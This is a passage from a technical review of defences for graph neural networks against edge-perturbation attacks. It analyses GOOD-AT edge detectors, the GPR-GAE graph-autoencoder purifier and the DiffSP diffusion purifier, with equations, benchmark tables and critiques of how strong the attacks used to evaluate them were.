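This is an argument against adversarial training with a global budget, and Li and colleagues accept that limits per node or per edge could fix the problem. Gosch and colleagues used such limits in LRBCD. GOOD-AT instead avoids the problem by training its detectors to predict whether an attack created an edge. That label stays correct even if the edge has changed the node's most probable class.

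Li and colleagues also point out that an adversarial edge is a separate object, unlike noise in a photograph, which blends into the image. A defender who finds the edge can delete it.

### Adversarial edges as out-of-distribution data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source than the data a model trained on, and models often handle them badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, had already argued that attacks work by creating such a mismatch. They described each node by the average of its neighbours' features, $\tilde x$, and measured the mismatch between training and test nodes as

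$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid c)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of classes. On a clean graph the two distributions should match. A poisoning attacker who wants to separate them should concentrate on the smaller group of nodes, where each change shifts the average more.

Metattack concentrates its changes around the training nodes without being instructed to. On Cora, with 10% of the nodes used for training and a 5% budget, it made 253 changes, and 251 of them touched a training node. That is about one change per training node, whereas the same budget spread over the test nodes would be one change for every eight. When the training set grew, Metattack moved its changes towards the test nodes. In an evasion attack the weights are already fixed, so the attacker should make all its changes around the test nodes.

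GOOD-AT applies the same idea to single edges. It assumes that genuine edges come from one distribution and the attack's edges from another. A low Jaccard score, or an effect on small singular values, reflects only part of the difference between them, and an attacker can easily avoid producing any one such sign. A neural network trained on many examples could capture more of the difference. OOD detectors usually have too few abnormal examples to train on, but here the defender can make as many as they like by attacking the clean graph repeatedly. The approach assumes that the real attacker's edges will resemble the simulated ones.

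### The algorithm

1. Train a two-layer GCN $f$ on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Attack it with PGD, the method of Xu and colleagues. PGD draws its final edge flips at random, so each run produces a different altered graph $\hat A$.
3. Describe the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by joining four vectors end to end: $e_{uv} = [\,f(\hat A,X)_u,\; f(\hat A,X)_v,\; x_u,\; x_v\,]$.
4. Train a small two-layer network to give a high score to the adversarial edges and a low score to the original ones.
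5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $K$ detectors.
6. At test time, score every edge of the incoming graph with all $K$ detectors. Delete the edge if at least one score is above a threshold, then run the fixed GCN on what remains.

On Cora, each endpoint contributes 7 class scores and 1,433 features, so $e_{uv}$ has 2,880 entries. The class scores show whether the GCN puts the two nodes in different classes, but the attack can distort them. The raw features guard against this because the attack changes only links.

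The *GOOD-AT* code published by the user likuanppd uses 20 detectors, simulated attacks that change 30% of the edges, and a threshold of 0.1, which is below the paper's tuning range of 0.2 to 0.9. In these experiments Cora has 5,069 edges, because Li and colleagues keep only its largest connected component. Each simulated attack therefore makes about 1,520 changes, and twenty runs make about 30,000, with many repeats. The defence keeps a genuine edge only if all twenty detectors score it at or below 0.1.

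### What "any detector flags" does to clean edges

Suppose each detector flags an adversarial edge with probability $r$ and a clean edge with probability $q$, and that the detectors make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one of them flags the edge is

$$R = 1-(1-r)^K \quad\text{for an adversarial edge,}\qquad Q = 1-(1-q)^K \quad\text{for a clean one.}$$

With $r = 30\%$ and $q = 0.5\%$, the numbers on Cora are:

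| Detectors | Adversarial edges caught | Clean edges deleted | Number out of 5,069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% | 25 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.5% | 125 |
| 10 | 97% | 4.9% | 248 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 9.5% | 484 |

Combining weak detectors soon produces a strong one, but going from 10 to 20 detectors adds three points of recall and nearly doubles the loss of genuine edges. Real detectors are not independent, because they all train on the same clean edges and on similar attacks. They would probably flag many of the same edges, making both recall and the loss of genuine edges rise more slowly than in the table.

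In Li and colleagues' experiments, the loss of clean edges did not visibly harm accuracy. Going from 5 to 20 detectors raised accuracy under PGD with a 15% budget from 73.4% to 76.8% on Cora and from 63.5% to 67.8% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs also rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.3% on Cora and from 74.8% to 75.5% on Citeseer. Using more than 20 detectors brought no further improvement.

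These clean accuracies are less reassuring than they look, because the test was transductive. The clean edges that the detectors had to keep at test time were the same ones they had been trained to classify as clean. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 word features that nearly identify it, so a detector could partly memorise the original links. Gosch and colleagues showed a similar effect in adversarial training, where a flexible GNN became almost perfectly robust on Cora by memorising which label went with each node's features. It was trained against a budget of 100% of the edges, with labels predicted from the clean graph.

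Li and colleagues therefore ran an inductive test as well. They removed the test nodes, trained the GCN and the detectors on the rest, and used PGD on the validation nodes to produce adversarial edges. Only then did they restore the test nodes and attack them. These are the accuracies in per cent with a budget of 10%:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.3 | 49.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 58.9 | 50.0 |
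| Soft-Median | 67.2 | 62.3 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| GOOD-AT | 76.0 | 69.2 |

Memorisation cannot explain GOOD-AT's lead here, since the detectors had never seen the test nodes. But the smallest attack budget in this experiment was 2.5%, so it did not measure accuracy on an unattacked graph. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) reports an inductive comparison in which GOOD-AT lowered a GCN's clean accuracy by 3.4 points on Citeseer and 2.1 on Pubmed. Deleting too many unfamiliar genuine edges would produce such a loss.

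### Results against attacks made for other models

The largest test used the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published as a unit test, scored by the relative area under the robustness curve. A GCN whose accuracy never fell under attack would score 0.61 on Cora and 0.22 on Citeseer. In the evasion setting on Cora, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on each of the eight sets of attacks, while the undefended GCN scored between 0.32 and 0.58. On Citeseer, GOOD-AT scored between 0.10 and 0.18, and the GCN between 0.03 and 0.17. GOOD-AT lost at most about a tenth of the attainable score on Cora, but up to about half on Citeseer.

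For GOOD-AT these are all transfer attacks, and the test is transductive, which favours its detectors.

GOOD-AT needs a clean graph to train on, so it does not apply to poisoning. Against poisoning, Li and colleagues use self-training, which exploits the attackers' preference for training nodes. They train an MLP on the labelled nodes' features, use it to label the test nodes it is most confident about, cut the links between training and test nodes, and train a GCN on the test part. On Cora, this method scored 0.45 to 0.47 against every set of poisoning attacks, while a plain GCN scored as low as 0.11.

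An attacker can get around self-training by spreading the changes over the whole graph. Li and colleagues found that doing so weakens Metattack. With a 20% budget, a plain GCN kept 66.8% accuracy on Cora, compared with 60.3% under the original attack. They tested only the GCN, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy the self-trained model would lose.

### The adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues also attacked GOOD-AT directly, giving the attacker full access to the trained detectors. They modified PGD in two ways.

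Resampling leaves PGD's optimisation unchanged and alters only the final draw. If the detectors flag an edge in the draw, the attacker discards it, sets its probability to zero, and keeps drawing until the budget is used up. The penalty method changes the optimisation by adding the detectors' average score to the loss that the attacker minimises:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{atk}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j}\hat A_{ij}\,f_d^{k}(e_{ij}).$$

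Here $f_d^k$ is the $k$-th detector and $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to look normal. The sum covers only entries of $\hat A$ above a cut-off, to save computation. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent.

| Budget | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| 9% | 72.2 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
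| 15% | 66.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

Resampling was the stronger attack and lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by about five points at the largest budget. The size of this drop is uncertain, because two experiments differ by almost as much in their accuracy under ordinary PGD at that budget. This experiment gives 81.6%, while the one that varies the number of detectors gives 76.8% with 20 detectors.

Even so, GOOD-AT stayed about ten points above the undefended GCN. When every adversarial edge escapes detection, GOOD-AT is little more than a plain GCN, so the unflagged edges must be less harmful. They did less than half the damage of ordinary PGD. Li and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the more an edge hurts the classifier, the further it lies from the genuine edges and the easier it is to detect. They have no proof, but a plausible mechanism is that the most damaging links join nodes of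 different classes, and the detectors' input includes the GCN's class scores for both endpoints. Attacks adapted to other defences, by contrast, often remain strong against models they were not made for.

Another possible explanation is that the adaptive attacks are weak. Resampling first optimises as if there were no detectors, then discards the edges they would flag. This leaves edges that PGD had ranked lower, and the attack never searches for unflagged edges that work well together. An attacker could exclude flagged pairs from the start, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues did against the Jaccard filter. Cora's largest connected component has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes. If the detectors flagged 99% of them, about 31,000 would remain, roughly forty times the 760 changes that a 15% budget allows. The flags depend partly on the GCN's outputs, which shift as the graph changes, so the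 attacker would have to update the excluded pairs during the attack.

The penalty method is flawed in a different way because it penalises the average score, while GOOD-AT deletes an edge based on its highest score. With 20 detectors and a threshold of 0.1, GOOD-AT deletes an edge that one detector scores at 0.9 and the others at 0, though its average is only 0.045. It keeps an edge that every detector scores at 0.08, which has a higher average. The penalty therefore favours the edge that GOOD-AT deletes. Penalising the highest score, or a smooth version of it, would match GOOD-AT's deletion rule.

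The 76.5% is thus an upper bound on GOOD-AT's robust accuracy at that budget, and probably a loose one. Lee and Park did not tighten it. They used only transfer attacks on GOOD-AT, because its all-or-nothing deletion step blocks gradients. The detectors are small differentiable networks, so replacing the deletion step with a steep but smooth curve would remove much of that obstacle.

### Dependence on PGD

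The detectors train only on edges made by PGD. Li and colleagues tested them on PRBCD and a greedy variant of it, and accuracy on Cora stayed at or above 82% for budgets up to 15%. They suggest that different attacks produce similar edges because there are far fewer ways to change links than to change pixels. However, PRBCD is closely related to PGD and follows the same kind of gradient. The experiment does not cover attackers who alter features, which Li and colleagues explicitly leave aside, or attackers who inject nodes designed to resemble their neighbours, as HAO does. Both kinds of attacker control half of the detector's input for every link they add.

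The detectors depend less on the choice of classifier. Those that Li and colleagues trained with a GCN also protected three other GNNs when placed in front of them. Among later work, *GPromptShield* uses detectors of this type to find the endpoints of suspect edges and then adjusts those nodes' features, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) also trains an edge detector on PGD's changes.

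PGD's dense matrix also limits the size of the graph. Ngo and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to run PGD on OGB-arXiv, as did Lee and Park when they tried to train GOOD-AT on it. The memory problem arises in training, because at test time the detectors score only existing edges. For OGB-arXiv's 1.17 million edges and 20 detectors, that is about 23 million evaluations of a small network, which takes little compute. Generating the training edges with PRBCD would avoid the dense matrix, and it might work about as well, since Li and colleagues found that the two attacks' edges are similar.

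## GPR-GAE: an autoencoder that rebuilds the graph in steps

GOOD-AT needs a trained classifier before it can train its detectors. GPR-GAE, a purifier that Lee and Park presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, trains without a classifier or class labels. It is a graph autoencoder, a neural network that turns a graph into a list of numbers for each node and then predicts from those numbers which edges the graph should have. It learns to rebuild the original graph from randomly damaged copies. At test time it lowers the weight of suspect edges over several steps, and an ordinary classifier then runs on the weighted graph.

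### Why train the purifier separately

Lee and Park divide the loss that adversarial training minimises according to which nodes the attack reaches. With a two-layer GCN, these are the nodes within two links of a change. If a share $\lambda$ of the nodes is out of reach, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{v\,\text{unaffected}}\big[\ell(f(G,v),y_v)\big] + (1-\lambda)\max_{G'}\,\mathbb E_{v\,\text{affected}}\big[\ell(f(G',v),y_v)\big].$$

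The first term is for accuracy on the clean graph $G$ and the second is for robustness on the altered graph $G'$, with a single set of weights trained on both. A larger budget shrinks $\lambda$, which puts more emphasis on altered neighbourhoods, some of which may no longer support the old label. Lee and Park argue that this is why most adversarial training uses small budgets, which leaves the model unprepared for stronger attacks.

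The formula only sorts the nodes. It does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, and $\lambda$ also depends on the attacker's choice of $G'$. Lee and Park's results on Cora show a modest conflict at most. Adversarial training changed clean accuracy by between −2.2 and +1.3 points compared with self-training the same GNN, and the standard deviations were mostly one to two points.

A better argument for separating the purifier from the classifier is that the purifier's training target, the original graph, stays correct however many edges the damage changes. The purifier can therefore train on far more damage than a classifier could tolerate. The same argument applies to GOOD-AT's detectors.

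### Damaging the graph at random

In each round of training, the program damages the training graph in three steps:

1. It adds random edges between unlinked nodes, 1.5 times as many as the graph already has.
2. It deletes 20% of the original edges and 20% of the added ones.
3. It gives every remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

A graph with 4,000 edges therefore gains 6,000 fake ones, then loses 800 genuine and 1,200 fake edges. The purifier receives the remaining 8,000 edges, of which 60% are fake. It should give high scores to all 4,000 original edges and low scores to all 6,000 fake ones, including those that step 2 deleted from its input. The random weights prepare the purifier for test time, when it processes graphs with fractional weights it produced itself.

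Training involves no attack, so it takes little compute and, unlike GOOD-AT's, does not depend on PGD. However, random fake edges are easy to recognise, and an attacker can pick pairs more carefully. With seven equally common classes, six out of seven random pairs join different classes, so the purifier can do well in training just by rejecting links between unrelated nodes.

The clean graph is never a training input either, since every input contains fake edges. The graphs that Lee and Park used to select the final model also had between 0.3 and 3 fake edges for every genuine one. The purifier therefore has to extrapolate when it is given an unattacked graph, so its clean accuracy is worth checking separately.

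### Filters that can subtract a neighbour

A graph autoencoder made of GCN layers is poor at detecting fake links, because averaging makes linked nodes more alike. Suppose a fake link joins two nodes with the values 1 and −1 and no other links. One GCN layer with $W=1$ gives both nodes the value $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, so a decoder that links similar nodes would predict the fake link.

GPR-GAE replaces the GCN layers with generalized PageRank (GPR) filters. Filter $k$ computes

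$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,S^m H^{(0)},\qquad H^{(0)}=XW_n,\qquad S=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

$X$ holds the node features and $W_n$ is a matrix of learned weights. $S$ is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's degree weighting but without self-links. Each multiplication by $S$ moves information one link further, and the learned coefficient $\gamma_{k,m}$, which can be negative, sets the weight of information from $m$ links away. In the example, $S$ swaps the two nodes' values, so a filter with $\gamma_{1,0}=1$ and $\gamma_{1,1}=-1$ gives them $1-(-1)=2$ and $-1-1=-2$, and the fake link now makes the nodes look more different.

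Lee and Park use eight filters that reach from zero to seven links away. Each produces 128 numbers per node, and joining them end to end gives a vector $h_i$ of 1,024 numbers for node $i$. The zero-link filter keeps the node's own transformed features, which an attack on links cannot change. On both Cora and Chameleon, the trained filters had varied coefficients, some negative. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier performed poorly, especially under attack.

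To score the edge between $i$ and $j$, the decoder joins the two nodes' vectors and passes them through two sets of weights:

$$E_{ij}=\phi\big([h_i,h_j]\big)W_e,\qquad \hat A_{i\to j}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\phi(E_{ij})W_d\big),\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(\hat A_{i\to j}+\hat A_{j\to i}\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a non-linear function, and the sigmoid turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Averaging makes the result independent of the order of the two nodes. Because the decoder has its own weights, it can learn which combinations of nodes make a plausible link and doesn't have to rely on similarity.

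### The training loss and its sign

Lee and Park print the main part of the training loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{restore}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\mathcal E}\log(1-\hat A_{ij})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal E_{\text{inject}}|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\mathcal E_{\text{inject}}}\log\hat A_{ij},$$

where $\mathcal E$ holds the original edges and $\mathcal E_{\text{inject}}$ the fake ones. Ordinary cross-entropy would have $-\log\hat A_{ij}$ for the original edges and $-\log(1-\hat A_{ij})$ for the fake ones. Minimising the printed version still moves every score in the right direction, because $\log(1-\hat A_{ij})$ falls as the score of a genuine edge rises towards 1.

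However, the printed loss has no lower limit, and it pushes hardest on genuine edges that already score high. Its gradient with respect to a genuine edge's raw score, before the sigmoid, has size $\hat A_{ij}$, whereas the cross-entropy gradient has size $1-\hat A_{ij}$. For a genuine edge that the purifier wrongly scores at 0.1, the gradient has size 0.1 under the printed loss and 0.9 under cross-entropy. At a score of 0.9, these sizes are swapped. The printed formula is probably a slip, since Lee and Park name binary cross-entropy as the loss in a closely related experiment in their appendix.

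A smaller term, with weight 0.2, penalises the squared difference between $\hat A_{i\to j}$ and $\hat A_{j\to i}$.

### One step for a single edge

At test time, the purifier scores the edges and moves each weight towards its score:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+\alpha\big(\hat A^{(t)}-A^{(t)}\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In the worked example from the background section, two fake links to class B nodes pushed the target's representation down to −0.132, and the classifier put it in class B. Each of these links starts with weight 1. Suppose the purifier scores them at 0.3 and $\alpha=0.5$. Their new weight is

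$$1+0.5\,(0.3-1)=0.65.$$

If the genuine links keep a weight of 1, the target's representation rises to about 0.017, just enough to return it to class A. The purifier then runs again on the new weights. The fake neighbours now contribute less to the target's own vector, so the mismatch between the target and these neighbours should be easier to detect. If their score falls to 0.1, their weight becomes $0.65+0.5\,(0.1-0.65)=0.375$ and the target's representation rises to about 0.163.

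Lee and Park set $\alpha=1$ in their experiments, so each step replaces every weight with its latest score. The process stops when the total change falls to 0.1% of the graph's weight or after five steps. The classifier receives the fractional weights unchanged, with no threshold for deleting edges.

Lee and Park also tried a single step followed by a cut-off at 0.1 on Citeseer. This variant was more accurate on the clean graph but lost much more accuracy under attack. The comparison doesn't show how much repeating the step helps, because the variant also replaced fractional weights with a hard cut-off.

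The purifier probably cannot restore links that an attacker has deleted. In their analysis of computational complexity, Lee and Park count only the edges already in the graph at each step, so a missing edge would never receive a score. This matters little against attacks like Metattack, which mostly add edges, but it means that in practice GPR-GAE re-weights existing edges.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

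Repeated steps could in principle go round in circles. Lee and Park prove that they settle down if the purifier $f$ is a contraction near the clean graph, which means that for any two nearby graphs

$$\|f(A_1)-f(A_2)\|\le L\,\|A_1-A_2\|\quad\text{with } L<1.$$

Each step then multiplies the distance between any two graphs by at most $1-\alpha(1-L)$, which is below 1, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the process converges to a single graph $A^*$ for any step size. With $L=0.4$, five steps reduce the distance to at most about 1% of its original value if $\alpha=1$, and to at most about 37% if $\alpha=0.3$.

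Convergence does not make $A^*$ the right graph. A purifier that returned an empty graph for every input would have $L=0$ and converge in one step. To recover the clean graph $A$, the purifier must also leave it unchanged, so that $f(A)=A$. Lee and Park expect training to produce this property, at least approximately. If the purifier alters the clean graph by an amount $\delta=\|f(A)-A\|$, the contraction gives

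$$\|A^*-A\|\;\le\;\|f(A^*)-f(A)\|+\|f(A)-A\|\;\le\;L\,\|A^*-A\|+\delta,$$

and therefore $\|A^*-A\|\le\delta/(1-L)$. With $L=0.4$, the final graph could be about 1.7 times as far from the clean one as a single pass would take it. Lee and Park estimated $L$ but did not report $\delta$, which determines whether the result is any good.

To estimate $L$ on each of six graphs, they made 100 pairs of altered versions of the test graph by adding random edges, and recorded the largest ratio between the change in the purifier's output and the change in its input. The estimates ranged from 0.28 on Citeseer to 0.46 on Cora-ML. Because each is the largest ratio in a sample, it is only a lower bound on the true constant.

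Testing with random edges also favours the purifier. Suppose two graphs differ by one edge, which the purifier scores at 0.3. The outputs differ by at least 0.3 at that edge, which is consistent with $L=0.4$. If an attacker instead finds a fake edge that the purifier scores at 0.9, the ratio is at least 0.9, and the purifier keeps most of the edge's weight. The estimates therefore mainly show that the purifier gives low scores to random edges, as it was trained to do.

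The attack results show that the contraction assumption fails for some graphs within the attacker's reach. If $f$ were a contraction over every such graph, the clean and attacked graphs would converge to the same $A^*$, and the classifier would be equally accurate on both. On Cora, however, the accuracy of a GCN behind GPR-GAE fell from 79.4% to 61.3% under the strongest attack. Stopping after five steps is unlikely to explain this 18-point gap if only about 1% of the original difference remains.

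### Direct attacks on Cora

Lee and Park ran their main test in the inductive setting. The attacker had full knowledge of the purifier and the classifier. The budget is

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \epsilon\sum_{v\in V_t} d_v/2 \Big\rfloor,$$

where $V_t$ is the set of attacked nodes and $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. The attacked nodes are the test nodes, 10% of the graph, so $\epsilon=0.5$ does not mean that the attacker changes half of all edges. Cora has about 270 test nodes with an average of 3.9 links each, which makes the budget about 260 changes, or 5% of the graph's edges. That is roughly one change per test node.

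The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The global budget is the only limit on PRBCD, while LRBCD also caps the changes at each node. GPRGNN, a GNN that learns a single GPR filter, was the most robust model under adversarial training. The adversarially trained models in the table were trained against PRBCD with $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Model | Clean | PRBCD, 0.1 | PRBCD, 0.25 | PRBCD, 0.5 | LRBCD, 0.5 |
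|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 | 51.7 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 75.6 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 59.1 |

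At the largest budget, 0.5, the purifier raised the GCN's accuracy from 29.3% to 61.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model reached 48.5%, almost the same as Soft-Median-GDC, which had no adversarial training. Adversarial training used a budget of 0.2, so the attacks at 0.5 were much larger than those the models were trained on. But GPR-GAE also led at a budget of 0.1, where a GCN behind the purifier scored 7.6 points more than the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

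The choice of classifier made little difference, which supports the claim that the purifier works independently of it. Lee and Park put the purifier in front of four GNNs, each with and without self-training, and accuracy under PRBCD at $\epsilon=0.5$ was between 59.9% and 65.2%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. GPR-GAE also led on Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed, and on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often differ in class.

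### How strong the direct attack was

At test time, every step of GPR-GAE uses sigmoids and weighted sums, with no hard decisions. The attacker can therefore backpropagate through the classifier and all the purification steps to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each possible edge flip.

Lee and Park tuned the attack with reasonable care, more than went into the original tests of Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. They tried eight loss functions and three block sizes on GPRGNN with GPR-GAE. A plain margin loss consistently worked best against the purifier, while a variant that flattens out for nodes far from the decision boundary worked best against the other models, so they used each loss where it worked best. Each PRBCD attack ran for 400 steps and then another 100 with a shrinking step size.

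All the direct attacks were nevertheless versions of one method. Lee and Park did not run PGD, which needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, because it used too much memory. A calculation supports their explanation. For each edge, the decoder handles a joined vector of 2,048 numbers and an edge vector of 512, in both directions and over five steps. Storing these would take about 100 kilobytes per edge, or nearly 230 gigabytes for the 2.2 million pairs of nodes in Citeseer.

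A direct attack on OGB-arXiv was also infeasible, because the existing edges alone would need about 118 gigabytes of memory. Lee and Park suggest that this could count as an advantage of the purifier. It is a weak one, because an attacker can store only the edge weights between steps and recompute everything else in batches while working backwards. This standard technique saves memory but takes longer.

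A more serious concern is that the purification steps may weaken the gradients. Where the contraction holds with $L=0.4$, five steps shrink the effect of a small change in an input edge weight to at most about 1% of its original size. A gradient attack then has little signal to follow, even if large changes would do damage. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences that evaluate a network repeatedly can make gradients vanish in this way. Attacks still lowered GPR-GAE's accuracy by 18 points, so the gradients were not useless, but 61.3% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

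A search that uses no gradients would be a good check. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) attacks GNNs with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random sets of edge flips and measures the model's accuracy on each. It keeps the most damaging sets, combines pairs of them and replaces some flips at random. The replacements always touch an attacked node, and the search stops using flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. On average, EvA lowered accuracy by a further 11% compared with the best earlier attack. PRBCD hardly improved with more computation, whereas EvA kept improving with more sets and more rounds, which suggests that PRBCD was getting stuck.

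EvA would be a suitable attack for testing GPR-GAE. It uses only the final predictions, so weak gradients would not hinder it, and each trial is an ordinary run of the purifier and classifier. GPR-GAE can do these runs in batches on OGB-arXiv, so the memory limit that prevented a direct attack on that dataset would not apply. Checking whether GPR-GAE keeps its lead over adversarial training would require running EvA on both models, because it could also lower the adversarially trained model's 48.5% accuracy.

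### Comparison with earlier purifiers

In the direct attacks on Cora, Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with adversarial training and robust architectures, but with no other purifier. To compare it with other purifiers, they used transfer attacks, computing PRBCD against a plain GCN and giving every defence the same altered graphs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that the defence ran out of memory.

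| Graph | Budget $\epsilon$ | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | GOOD-AT | GCN with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | none | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.25 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 68.7 |
| Citeseer | 0.5 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Pubmed | none | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| Pubmed | 0.25 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Pubmed | 0.5 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
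| OGB-arXiv | none | 70.8 | 67.6 | – | – | 69.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.25 | 43.1 | 43.9 | – | – | 49.2 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | – | – | 42.3 |

GPR-GAE had the best accuracy among the purifiers in every row. On Citeseer it lost 4.8 points at the largest budget, while GOOD-AT lost 11.5. Unlike the other purifiers, it did not lose accuracy on clean graphs. Lee and Park used GOOD-AT's public code, and the low threshold in that code may explain some of GOOD-AT's loss on clean graphs.

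The results on OGB-arXiv are much weaker. The purifier lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ it recovered only about nine of the 38 points that the GCN had lost. The graph has 40 classes and only 128 features per node, compared with 3,703 on Citeseer, so the features may give the purifier less information. The purifier also trained on a random 1% of the edges at a time. Lee and Park did not test which of these differences matters.

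They said they did not attack the earlier purifiers directly because these make discrete changes to the graph, which gradients cannot pass through, and each would need its own attack. Such attacks are feasible, though, as Mujkanovic and colleagues had already shown for Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN.

The transfer comparison therefore ranks the purifiers only against an attacker who does not know about them. It probably overstates the robustness of the older ones most, since SVD-GCN did far worse in the re-test when the attack took it into account. The ranking of GPR-GAE and GOOD-AT is less certain, because Li and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on GOOD-AT in a transductive test with different budgets, so those results are not directly comparable with GPR-GAE's adaptive results.

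### A re-run under poisoning

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* proposes a rival purifier and includes GPR-GAE among its baselines. It tests them against poisoning attacks, which change 25% or 50% of the edges before training, whereas Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE for attacks after training. A purifier trained on an altered graph is trained to reconstruct the attacker's edges along with the original ones.

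GPR-GAE's accuracy was stable under attack in this test. Under all six attacks it stayed between 64.7% and 65.6% on Citeseer, where a plain GCN fell as low as 38.3%, and between 72.1% and 72.8% on Cora-ML, where the GCN fell as low as 29.8%. But its accuracy on the clean graphs was only 65.2% on Citeseer and 74.8% on Cora-ML, eight and nine points below the GCN. On Pubmed it reached 84.9% on the clean graph, against 84.0% for the GCN, and kept between 79.5% and 84.0% under attack.

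The low clean accuracy on the small graphs contradicts Lee and Park's finding that the purifier barely lowers clean accuracy. Poisoning cannot be the cause, because the clean graphs contain no adversarial edges. The purifier may have suppressed most of the links in this set-up and left the classifier to rely on the features, which would also explain why the attacks made so little difference. Different settings could also explain the low accuracy, since researchers who propose a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline carefully.

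GPR-GAE was also slower than most of the alternatives. The whole procedure took 29 seconds on Cora and 53 on Pubmed, compared with 4 and 10 for the rival purifier, although SVD-GCN took 170 seconds on Pubmed. The same paper includes adaptive attacks on several defences but not on GPR-GAE, so it provides no independent check of the 61.3% figure on Cora.

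## DiffSP: purifying an attacked graph with a diffusion model

GPR-GAE re-weights the links already in a graph, so it probably cannot restore one that an attacker has deleted. DiffSP instead makes a new prediction of whether each pair of nodes should be linked. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds DiffSP around a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to reverse random noise. DiffSP adds noise to the incoming graph until the adversarial edges are hard to tell from random ones. It then removes the noise, which ideally removes the attack too. The diffusion model and the classifier both train on clean graphs, so the defender does not have to simulate attacks.

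### Adding noise to a graph

Image diffusion models add a small random number to every pixel. Doing the same to an adjacency matrix gives every pair of nodes a fractional link, so the graph no longer has definite connections. In *DiGress*, Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues (2022) instead used noise that adds and deletes whole links. In *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces*, Haefeli, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) found that discrete noise gave better graphs and cut denoising steps from 1,000 to 32.

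DiffSP uses the noise from DiGress for links and leaves the node features alone. A pair of nodes has two possible states, "no link" and "link". After $t$ of $T$ noise steps, the probabilities of moving from an original state (row) to a noisy state (column) are

$$\bar Q^{(t)}=\bar\alpha^{(t)} I+\big(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)}\big)\mathbf 1 m^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1-(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})\,d & (1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})\,d\\ (1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})(1-d) & \bar\alpha^{(t)}+(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})\,d\end{pmatrix}.$$

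Here $d$ is the density, the share of all node pairs that have a link, and $m=(1-d,\,d)$. Each pair keeps its state with probability $\bar\alpha^{(t)}$. Otherwise the process draws a new state, which is a link with probability $d$. The value of $\bar\alpha^{(t)}$ follows a cosine curve from about 1 at the start to 0 at step $T$, passing 0.5 near the halfway point.

Redrawing at the average density keeps the expected number of links constant. If a link and no link were equally likely, a fully noisy version of Cora would have about 1.8 million links instead of 5,429, and the model would need many steps to make the graph sparse again. Vignac and colleagues proved that, among noise distributions that treat all pairs alike, the one with the average density is closest to the real data in squared distance. *When Edge Independence Fails* (2026) still uses this matrix.

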